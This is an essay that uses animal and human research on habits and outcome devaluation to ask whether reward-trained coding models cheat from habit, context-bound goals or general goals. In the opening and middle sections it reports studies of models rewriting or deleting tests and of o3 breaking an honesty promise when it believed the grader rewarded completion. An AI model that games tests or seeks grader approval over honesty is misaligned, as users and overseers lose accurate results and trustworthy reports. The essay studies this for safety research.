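# What cue-triggered habits in animals suggest about context-dependent goals in trained AI

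## Actions done for an outcome and actions set off by a cue

Psychologists who study learning distinguish two kinds of animal action. An animal performs a *goal-directed action* because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently values. A *habit* is set off by a *cue*, a feature of the situation (such as a light, a place or a lever) that was present when the animal learned the action, whether or not the animal still values the outcome. The two can look alike. A rat pressing a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food or because it is in front of the lever. The standard test is to make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it stops pressing. People who train AI systems with rewards have similar difficulty telling the two kinds of behavior apart.

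Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant, a language model that writes and runs software, by rewarding solutions that pass a set of automatic tests. A user then asks the assistant to fix a bug. When one test keeps failing, the assistant opens the test file and changes the expected answer, after which the test passes.

Models do cheat to pass programming tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects. OpenAI's models cheated in a variety of ways, while Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a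 paper on rewards for coding agents, lists tampering with tests among the known shortcuts. In its mild example, an agent acknowledges a rule against modifying tests, then adds a new file to the test folder anyway.

The edit has at least three explanations. The assistant may have a *general goal* of making tests pass, which it would pursue wherever it had the chance. It may have a *context-dependent goal*, which it pursues flexibly but only in situations that activate it. It would then try one trick after another to get a passing result in a coding session, but show no such interest elsewhere. Or the edit may be a habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* summarizes the classical theory, in which an agent first acts to get an outcome, and repetition then strengthens the link between cue and response until the cue alone is enough to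 trigger the response. A failing test next to a file the assistant can edit might be such a cue.

The animal experiments supply hypotheses about what reward might produce, and designs for testing which is right, but they do not show that neural networks work like brains. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out that the tasks in these experiments are simple and that a machine can solve a simple task in many ways. If a machine behaves like the animal, that shows only that the machine's computation is enough to produce the behavior. Unlike rats, language models also learn from text that includes descriptions of habits, and they may reproduce the pattern from those descriptions.

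*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right about intentions, but the experiments don't have to measure intentions. They compare how often an agent acts when an outcome has value with how often it acts when the outcome has none. "Wanting" an outcome can be shorthand for this sensitivity to its value. The method still involves some interpretation, because the experimenter has to guess which outcome to make worthless.

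### What each explanation predicts

Two changes to the situation distinguish the explanations. One is to make passing tests worthless, for example by convincing the assistant that the tests are obsolete and nobody will run or look at them again. The other is to remove the coding cues (test files, error messages, a terminal) but keep some checks that the assistant could still pass by cheating.

| Explanation | Passing becomes worthless, coding cues stay | Coding cues go, passing keeps its value |
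|---|---|---|
| General goal | Editing stops | Cheating continues, by whatever means the new setting allows |
| Context-dependent goal | Editing stops | Cheating stops |
| Habit | Editing continues | Editing stops |

Making the outcome worthless distinguishes a habit from both kinds of goal, and removing the cues distinguishes a general goal from a habit or a context-dependent goal. Identifying a context-dependent goal therefore requires both tests, done separately.

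To show that removing a cue switches off the goal itself, an experimenter has to keep the outcome within reach after removing the cue. An assistant that wants tests to pass in every context will still do nothing about it in a chat about gardening, because there are no tests to pass. Experiments with rats can be ambiguous in the same way. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets by pressing a lever, but only while a tone was on. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and rarely outside it, yet even after 66 sessions they pressed less once the pellets had become repulsive to them. So a cue can control when an animal performs an action that still depends on its outcome. But the rats may well have wanted pellets all day long, and rarely pressed outside the tone because pressing then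 produced none.

Another clue is whether a model switches methods when one is blocked. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, cheating fell most clearly for models like Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests. Other ways of cheating remained, such as writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer. If a model turned to one of these when it could no longer edit tests, it would look like it was pursuing a goal, though it could also have learned several separate habits.

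In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report behavior that looks more like a habit. On about 3% of ordinary programming problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script after its solution had already passed, which gained it nothing. The researchers attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up test files it had created. In that case, a test script it hadn't created triggered the same cleanup. This explanation is a guess, and a model that valued a clean folder would also delete the script.

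Real cases will often be mixed. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, imagine a man who has a beer every day after work. If he drinks to get drunk, another drink of the same strength will do. If he drinks out of habit, he takes the beer even when he isn't thirsty, but wouldn't at another time or place. Still, the beer is part of an evening he wants to enjoy, so a habit can be part of pursuing a goal. Eder and Dignath treat the difference as one of degree, with habits depending more on the context and goal-directed actions more on the outcome. An AI assistant might likewise pursue a user's request flexibly but edit a test file by rote along the way.

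### What reward changes in a model

A language model is a network that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called *weights*. The model's *context* is the text available to it at a given moment: instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, and the results of its commands. An agent's *policy* maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. For a coding assistant, *s* is everything in the context and *a* might be a command that opens a file.

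Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of existing text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they then collect examples of the behavior they want and adjust the model's weights to make those examples more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts, a grader (often a set of tests) gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

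A rat sees and eats its food pellet, but a model need not encounter its reward in this sense, which is a score sent to the training procedure. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that trained agents will not come to care mainly about reward itself. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the passing test, whether that was a plan for getting tests to pass or a reflex triggered by the file. An AI experiment that makes an outcome worthless must therefore use an outcome the model can represent, such as a passing test.

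The outcome a model acts for could also be the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They add that reward-seeking can vary with the setting. A model with a context-dependent goal of this kind might be guided by what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning.

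High scores in training don't show which of these a model has learned. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, discuss rival accounts of an AI that does well under reinforcement learning. It might pursue reward, have a bundle of context-dependent patterns, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, among other possibilities. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that AIs that behave almost identically in training can behave in radically different ways once deployed.

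Finding the same cheating on new programming problems doesn't help much either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and found that it carried over to a harder set of problems at lower rates. This counts against a reflex tied to the exact training problems. But the harder problems are still programming problems, so the result can't distinguish a general goal from one specific to coding.

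A new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged, so anything that carries over from an earlier conversation must be in the weights, as Schulz and Scheuber explain. The context can still change behavior enormously. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by rewording the prompt, mainly by telling the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The weights and the tests were the same both times, which counts against the idea that a test file alone sets off the cheating, although the wording of a prompt can also be a cue.

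### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists call the basic experiment *outcome devaluation*. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) traces its classic form to an early experiment by Adams. That form has four steps.

1. **Train.** A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. **Devalue.** Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat comes to reject the pellets.
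3. **Test without feedback.** The rat goes back to the lever, and pressing now delivers nothing.
4. **Compare with a control.** Other rats had the same training, the same pellets and the same drug, but the pellets and the drug came on separate days, so these rats still like the pellets.

If the rats that reject the pellets press less than the control rats, their pressing was goal-directed. If both groups press equally, it was a habit. Experimenters often find equal pressing after very long training.

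The third step, testing the rat without pellets, matters most to the experiment's reasoning. If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, the rat would press, get a pellet that now disgusts it, and press less the next time. Even a rat acting from pure habit would slow down, because it would be learning something new about pressing. Without pellets, the sickness can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it has already learned, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. The control group is necessary because all rats eventually slow down when pressing stops producing pellets.

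A rat might also keep pressing the lever because it still likes the food. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* includes a check for this. The experimenters let rats fill up on one of two foods for an hour, ran a ten-minute test without rewards, and then offered both foods freely to see whether the rats had lost their appetite for the first. Eder and Dignath think that many devaluations in the literature were incomplete. They also warn against treating a little remaining pressing as habit, since an animal may press a few times to find out whether the lever still works.

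The control is easy for a language model, because researchers can copy the model exactly and devalue the outcome for only one copy. Schulz and Scheuber suggest devaluing it either through a separate phase of training in which the outcome earns no reward or by telling the model plainly that the outcome is now worthless. Withholding feedback takes more care than it does with rats. Freezing the weights stops reward from changing them, but the model can still adjust within a conversation to messages that a test has passed or failed, so researchers have to remove those messages too.

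### Predicting food and earning it

Lever pressing is *instrumental* learning, in which an animal learns that an action earns an outcome. In *Pavlovian* learning, it learns that a cue predicts an outcome, as when a bell comes before food, and the cue then triggers responses. These responses can look purposeful. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up shortly before grain arrived, whatever the pigeon did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point. Williams and Williams then changed the procedure so that a peck canceled the grain. All ten pigeons that started under this rule still began pecking, and nine of them continued.

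A later study found less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the cue itself attracts some birds, while the place where food arrives attracts others.

The pigeons complicate the devaluation test. Pavlovian responses also tend to weaken when the outcome loses its value, as Smith and Graybiel note, so a drop after devaluation does not prove that an action was goal-directed. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) say that a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and that the animal must want that outcome at the time. Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. To test whether the animal's action reflects knowledge of what it leads to, an experimenter changes the action's effect, for instance by delivering the food just as often when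 the animal does not press. Goal-directed pressing then declines.

Højmark and colleagues did something close to this with language models. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, and trained them further on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty; the other set swapped the two. The models then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% when it rewarded honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. By late in training, the model's choice depended heavily on what it believed would earn approval, whereas a fixed response to the task would not vary with that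 belief. The documents did not change the value of approval itself, so this was not a devaluation test, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tried.

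## Rats and people whose reward has lost its value

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat that works for food learns anything about the food. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces the disagreement to Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull held that a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made, until the stimulus can trigger the response automatically, even in an animal that isn't very hungry. Tolman thought that animals form expectations about what leads to what and act on them.

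Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these accounts. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then made the experimental group averse to the food the lever had produced and the control group averse to the free food. Every rat had therefore learned to reject a food, and the groups differed only in whether pressing had earned it. In a test where pressing produced no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

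This happened both when the two foods came on separate days and when they alternated within each session. Later tests, in which the rats could work for food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Any sluggishness or wariness of eating caused by an aversion should therefore have been equal in both groups, so the difference had to come from what the rats knew about the lever. Hull's account does not obviously allow for such knowledge.

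De Wit, Kindt and colleagues recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) that Dickinson and his colleagues were also the first to show that much longer training turns the pressing into a habit. The amount of training needed depends heavily on the procedure. According to Bouton, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when rats have long, uninterrupted sessions with the lever. But his rats that could earn pellets only while a tone was on were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

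### Why counting repetitions isn't enough

On a *ratio schedule*, a rat gets food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press delivers it, so pressing faster brings hardly any extra. Habits appear sooner on interval schedules. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues trace this finding to a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues.

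They also describe mice that Gremel and Costa trained on both kinds of schedule. Essentially the same press earned the same pellet in both contexts, but the same mouse pressed out of habit in one and to get the pellet in the other.

A popular explanation for why interval schedules produce habits is that the animal experiences little connection between how hard it works and how much reward it gets. Bouton notes that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether this also explains habits formed through long practice. His own group's results point instead to the predictability of the reward. The rats that stayed goal-directed after 1,054 rewarded presses had received no pellet during about half of the tones. When the researchers ensured that every tone brought at least one pellet, and matched the total number of rewarded presses, the pressing became a habit.

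Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable, but this doesn't explain everything his group found. When the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was predictable, and Bouton says he has no complete explanation for the difference.

Having a choice can prevent habits from forming. Colwill and Rescorla in the 1980s, and later Kosaki and Dickinson, trained rats on two actions that each earned a different food. The rats remained sensitive to the value of each food even after enough training to make a single action habitual. One proposal is that a rat with two options keeps experiencing what happens when it doesn't take one of them, while a rat that presses a single lever at a high, constant rate rarely does. Watson and colleagues point out that this makes it awkward to generalize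 from rats to people, who readily form habits despite having many choices.

Whether rats press out of habit also depends on their surroundings. Steinfeld and Bouton used test chambers that differed in smell, appearance and feel. In one experiment, rats had a little lever training in one chamber and then a great deal in a second. The experimenters then paired the pellets with illness in both chambers. This reduced the rats' pressing in the first chamber but not in the second, where they had practiced most. In a further experiment, rats with the same history also pressed less in a third chamber, where they had never pressed a lever before. After all that practice, the rats evidently still knew that pressing brings pellets, and this knowledge carried over to new places better than the habit did.

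In the new chamber, the rats that still liked the pellets kept pressing, and the rats that had turned against them pressed less. The pressing continued without the habit's cues, but it now depended on whether the rats liked the pellets. An AI system could in principle show the same pattern. It would edit tests by rote in sessions that resemble its training, but in other sessions it would edit them only when a passing result was worth something. A researcher who removed the training cues and saw some editing continue might wrongly conclude that no habit had existed.

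A surprise can also restore goal-directed control without any change of place. Bouton's group gave well-practiced rats a single session in which the lever produced sucrose instead of the usual grain, or the reverse. Their pressing then became sensitive to the value of the original food again. In another experiment, unexpected access to an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. These results are evidence against the idea that habit learning erases what the animal knew about the outcome. They also mean that an experimenter can accidentally break a habit while preparing to test for it.

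### A habit that mice lost when one brain region went quiet

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tried to produce habits in mice whose heads are held still so that a microscope can follow the same neurons for days. Thirsty mice pressed a lever for a diluted nutrition drink, flavored with either chocolate or vanilla. At first every press earned a drink. After a day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds, the mice moved to one averaging 30 seconds. One group trained on this final schedule for two days and the other for seven, with one hour-long session a day.

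To devalue the drink, the researchers gave each of the 27 mice unlimited access to its training flavor for 45 minutes, then ran a ten-minute test without feedback. On a different day they did the same with the other flavor, to control for the effect of being full. The mice with two sessions pressed clearly less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while the mice with seven sessions pressed about equally on both days.

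Next the researchers reversed the rule, so that a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The mice with longer training pressed more and so received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more in a test without feedback a day later. This fits a habit that persists regardless of what pressing does. But the mice got feedback during the first of these sessions, so some of the difference may come from how quickly they learned the new rule.

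In the most informative part of the study, the researchers silenced neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier research had linked to habits. They used a virus to make the neurons sensitive to a silencing drug, then gave the drug before each test. Mice that had trained longer now pressed less again after filling up on their training flavor. Control mice with the same training and the same drug, but without the sensitive neurons, did not press less.

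This recovery rules out two mundane explanations for the persistent pressing. The mice might never have learned what the lever produced, or 45 minutes of drinking might have done too little to reduce their desire for the drink. If either were true, silencing the region should not have restored their sensitivity to the drink's value. The recovery also agrees with Bouton's evidence that animals retain knowledge of the outcome after a habit forms.

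An unexpected meal broke the habit in Bouton's rats, so it is a little surprising that the drinking session did not break it in Manusky's mice. But the mice had tasted both flavors repeatedly before training, so the free drink may not have surprised them much.

### Five failures in people

Psychologists have had much more trouble turning human actions into habits in the laboratory. For years, the only evidence that practice could do this came from one experiment with 31 people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers in a brain scanner press keys when abstract images appeared. One image signaled that pressing could earn M&Ms, and another that it could earn Fritos. Some volunteers trained on one day and others on three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without feedback, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group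 kept pressing.

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times, with 304 participants in all, to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible outside a scanner.

| Task | How the outcome lost its value | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on that wrist | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Responses fell by 74% on average, with no reliable effect of training |
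| Press a pedal to prevent a loud noise in one ear | Experimenters removed that earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Responses fell by 79% on average, with no steady change as training increased |
| Press a key to earn coins | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 32 or 160 repetitions per cue | Almost identical performance after short and long training |
| Press keys for M&Ms and Fritos (New York) | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Both groups favored the other snack to a similar degree |
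| Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | Participants could eat as much of one snack as they wanted | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Both groups favored the other snack to a similar degree |

For the last three experiments, a statistical comparison favored no effect of training by about four to one. The first two were less conclusive, and the noise experiment came close to showing an effect. But in the noise experiment, the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with half as much. If habits grow with practice, they should have been less sensitive.

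In De Wit and colleagues' snack experiments, participants still pressed a fair amount for the food they had just filled up on, as people with habits would, but more practice didn't increase that pressing. The researchers don't conclude that people have no habits. Participants may have had far too little practice. The researchers cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. They also mention small differences from Tricomi's procedure. For instance, they told participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, whereas Tricomi's group said so only on the first day. Bouton suggests that the participants may instead have formed habits, and that some detail of the procedure then switched them back to goal-directed control, as happened with his rats.

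Later studies have given evidence against the idea that the stress of lying in a noisy scanner may also have helped Tricomi's participants form habits. Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a scanner and found similar results after one day and three days of training. Pool and colleagues found the same when they ran the experiment at several sites.

Other procedures have had the same difficulty. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that a fivefold increase in avoidance training made no difference to people's habits, although all the training took place in one session. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes a similar failure when researchers changed what a response earned but not the value of the reward. At least one paper, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction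 in humans*, reports success. It attributes much of the earlier difficulty to laboratory training, which takes place in unfamiliar surroundings and compresses what would normally take weeks into a few sessions.

Habits tied to a place are easier to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people were given stale popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate it anyway, but in a meeting room the strength of that habit didn't predict what people ate. Of the human results, this one most resembles Bouton's results with rats in different chambers. However, the people already had their habits, so the experiment can't show how much repetition it took to form them.

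### Habits that appear when people have to hurry

People may form habits in these experiments and then suppress them. In most of the snack tests they could press at their own pace, which gave them time to remember that they were full. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that limited this time. Participants learned the correct response to each of four cues, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the cues. People with four days of practice gave the old response more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

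*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports the same pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned behaviors. People with more practice were biased toward the more familiar set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. If longer training had only tired people or weakened their self-control, the difference should have persisted in the slower responses.

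Time pressure doesn't reveal a habit in every task, though. After their second snack experiment, de Wit and colleagues gave participants a fast version in which each image stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds, and asked them to respond only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, participants pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Extra training again made no difference.

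This might be because, as Du and Haith (2025) argue, practice automates the choice of which response to prepare more than it automates starting to move. Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another, so an automatic choice would show up as an error, whereas participants in the snack task only had to sit still.

A person who passes a devaluation test without time pressure may still have a habit. These results are weaker evidence about value, because Hardwick's group changed which response was correct without changing the value of the outcome. An old response can intrude on a new one even when the person's goal stays the same.

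### Snacks that people still wanted

Pool and colleagues proposed a different explanation for their result: a single day of training had already made most people habitual, so two more days could add little. When they sorted participants by how much their behavior had changed after eating, about a third had clearly shifted toward the other snack, and about two thirds had hardly changed. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and drew a similar conclusion.

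Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of the people classed as habitual still wanted the snack. Participants who had eaten their fill of M&Ms could still have reasons to earn more. They didn't have to eat them right away and may have been able to take them home. They may have thought the experimenter wanted a high score, or pressed because the alternative was to sit and do nothing. Some may also have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment. In an experiment by Hogarth and Chase, smokers who had just been allowed to smoke still responded at high rates to cues for tobacco. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think this was because the smokers knew they would want cigarettes again later.

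To remove these reasons, they kept the structure of Tricomi's task but paid in money. The 107 student participants pressed keys to collect pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which counted equally toward a payment of up to €15. After one or three days of training, participants read that there was a crisis and that collecting gold would now reduce their money.

Again, the amount of training made no reliable difference to how far people cut back overall. But this time about two thirds of the participants fell into the group that responded strongly to devaluation, and most of the rest cut back at least a little. The less responsive group included 44% of the people with one day of training and only 23% of those with three. If one day made most people habitual, we would not expect three days to make them more responsive. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that the people with more training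 understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

They also found that people who rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant tended to cut back less. The rank correlation was 0.32 in the new experiment, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they reanalyzed the data of Pool and Gera, using the change in how much people liked each snack, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Self-reported hunger made no difference.

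Another problem was that the scoring classed some people in the new experiment as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. They had pressed so rarely during training that their rate could barely fall.

The objection is good, but it doesn't explain everything. The correlations are modest, so much of the variation between people has some other source. The new task also made gold costly, not just worthless, and people may well suppress a habit that loses them money but not a harmless one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison group with the old eating procedure would have helped. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a more thorough devaluation and how much from giving people a strong reason to stop.

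### Not knowing which response earns what

The devaluation test has had its largest practical influence in psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, distressing thoughts and repeat certain acts, such as checking that a relative is unharmed, to neutralize them. According to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Graybiel and Rauch proposed in 2000 that OCD involves maladaptive habits, partly because the brain regions implicated in it overlapped with those thought to support habits.

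Devaluation experiments seemed to support this. In one by Gillan and colleagues, patients and healthy volunteers learned to avoid shocks. After brief training, the two groups did equally well in the devaluation test. After 30 more trials per cue, the patients responded more often than the volunteers to avoid a shock that could no longer happen. It looks as if the habit formed faster in the patients.

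De Wit and colleagues came to doubt that interpretation after failing to strengthen habits in healthy people themselves. Patients and healthy volunteers might have formed the same habits, with only the volunteers able to override them. The patients' difficulty would then be with goal-directed control. In another study that de Wit and colleagues cite, patients who adjusted poorly to devaluation knew less about which response produced which outcome. Their performance was unrelated to how well they knew which response went with which cue. A person who doesn't know what a response produces can't stop making it when that outcome becomes worthless, even if they have practiced only briefly.

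Ironside (2023), in *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control*, examined the task that supplied most of the behavioral evidence for the habit theory. Participants see a picture of a fruit on a box and learn by trial and error which of two keys opens it to reveal another fruit. Later, some of the fruits inside lose their value. The boxes then appear in quick succession, and participants must respond only to those that contain valuable fruit. Researchers usually score the task by subtracting the percentage of responses to worthless boxes from the percentage of responses to valuable ones, and they take a low score as a sign of habit.

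A person acting out of habit would respond to every box and score zero, but someone who never learned the task and responds to few boxes of either kind also scores about zero. A score near zero therefore can't show whether a person has practiced the response until it is automatic or has barely learned it.

Among 114 people who completed the task in Ironside's study, failure to learn how cues, responses and outcomes were related strongly influenced the score. In those who were also clinically assessed, OCD was more closely associated with trouble carrying out goal-directed actions than with the insensitivity to value that defines a habit. Ironside argues that researchers should check how well each person learned the task before calling any later error a habit.

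### How to read a failed test

A failed devaluation test shows no difference, and Watson and colleagues warn that this result has many possible causes. The animal may be confused, or the experiment may include too few animals to reveal a difference that exists.

The length of the test can also affect the result. The gap between valued and devalued responding is often largest at the beginning and shrinks as all the animals stop responding, so the same rats can look goal-directed over a short test and habitual over a long one. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend showing how responding changes during the test.

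Acting may also take so little effort that there's no reason to stop. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* makes this point about experiments that weaken the link between response and reward without removing it. If pressing a key takes no effort and even slightly raises the chance of a reward, someone trying to earn as much as possible should keep pressing.

Habit becomes the better explanation when the experimenter can show that the particular agent no longer values the outcome, still knows which action produces it, and persists more in that action after more practice. Manusky's mice come close to meeting these conditions. Their persistence depended on the amount of training, and silencing one brain region made them sensitive again to the reward's loss of value, which would have been impossible if they hadn't known what the outcome was. Few of the human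 experiments with snacks come close to meeting the same conditions.

The same doubts apply to a coding assistant that keeps editing test files after a user says that nobody will run the tests. It may not have believed the user, or it may value a clean-looking result for some other reason. In either case, the editing would persist without being a habit.

Evidence is stronger when a habit and a goal lead to different actions, so that the habit produces a recognizable mistake. This idea is older than the devaluation test. Goodman describes a plus-shaped maze in which rats always start from the north arm and find food by turning right into the west arm. When the experimenter tests them from the south arm, a rat that has learned to turn right ends up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned where the food is goes west. Hardwick's time-pressure experiment has the same advantage, because a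 confused person would have no particular reason to give the old response over any other wrong one.

Luque and colleagues (also described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues) combined this idea with devaluation. When an outcome lost its value, participants had to make a different response from the one they had practiced. Under time pressure, even people who responded correctly were slower when the outcome had lost its value, and the delay grew with training.

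## Rats that suddenly wanted a cue for salt

In devaluation experiments, researchers take an outcome that an animal likes and make it worthless. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did the reverse in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught rats that a cue signaled something disgusting, then changed the rats' bodies so that the disgusting thing became worth having. They wanted to see how the rats would treat the cue before the rats could discover that the outcome was now worth having.

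The cue was a metal lever that slid out of the cage wall while a sound played. Pressing it did nothing. When the lever slid back after eight seconds, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats in a normal state gape in disgust at it. A lever on the opposite wall, with its own sound, signaled sugar water in the same way, and another lever signaled nothing. The 12 rats quickly learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

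After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had presumably never been in this state before. The researchers then presented the levers again, this time without any liquid. When the salt lever first reappeared, the rats went up to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None of them had tasted the salt water in the new state, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it would now taste good.

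After the injections, the rats still almost never approached the lever that signaled nothing, which suggests the injections hadn't just made them restless or ready to chew anything. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't rise either, though this is weaker evidence because it was high to begin with.

Later that day the researchers delivered the salt water again. The rats now made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they enjoy a taste, 40 times as often as on any previous day. Tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats' salt balance was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, even though they had enjoyed the salt water the last time they tasted it.

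The study used only twelve rats, but the effect was large and essentially all of them showed it. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. Stouffer and White's *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005) reports a similar result from a different procedure. Their rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. With no liquid in either compartment, rats that lacked salt preferred the one where they had drunk salt water, and normal rats preferred the other. These preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the two groups' states.

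### Neurons that respond to the salt cue

In an earlier experiment, Berridge's laboratory had played such cues to rats while recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that passes on signals from the reward circuits. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment. The rats learned that one tone came before very salty water and another before sugar water, while a control tone was followed by neither. In the normal state, only the sugar tone produced strong firing. After the rats developed a salt appetite overnight, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in the new state. Firing to the other tones did not increase.

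A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, so the recordings don't show whether the salt tone had changed from repulsive to attractive or only from neutral to attractive. The rats that first avoided the salt lever and later nibbled it are clearer evidence of a reversal.

In a separate set of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. When the salt lever appeared to rats with a salt appetite, Fos in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, was about 1,700% higher than in normal rats. The appetite alone produced smaller increases in fewer places.

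Berridge's group attributes the attraction to circuits that use the chemical messenger dopamine. A 2019 study, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, gives some reason for caution. Dopamine neurons responded to a salty taste as good when rats lacked salt and as bad when they didn't, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the rats' appetite for salt unchanged. The study measured responses to salt itself, so dopamine could still be necessary for the attraction to a cue.

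### Thirsty rats that did not favor sugar water

Rats have failed a test similar to the one they passed with salt. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes experiments in which Dickinson and Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning sugar water and the other dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without feedback.

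Sugar water relieves thirst and pellets don't, so a thirsty rat that knew what each action earned should have favored the one that earned sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty; otherwise, they showed no preference. Psychologists use the term *incentive learning* for how an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

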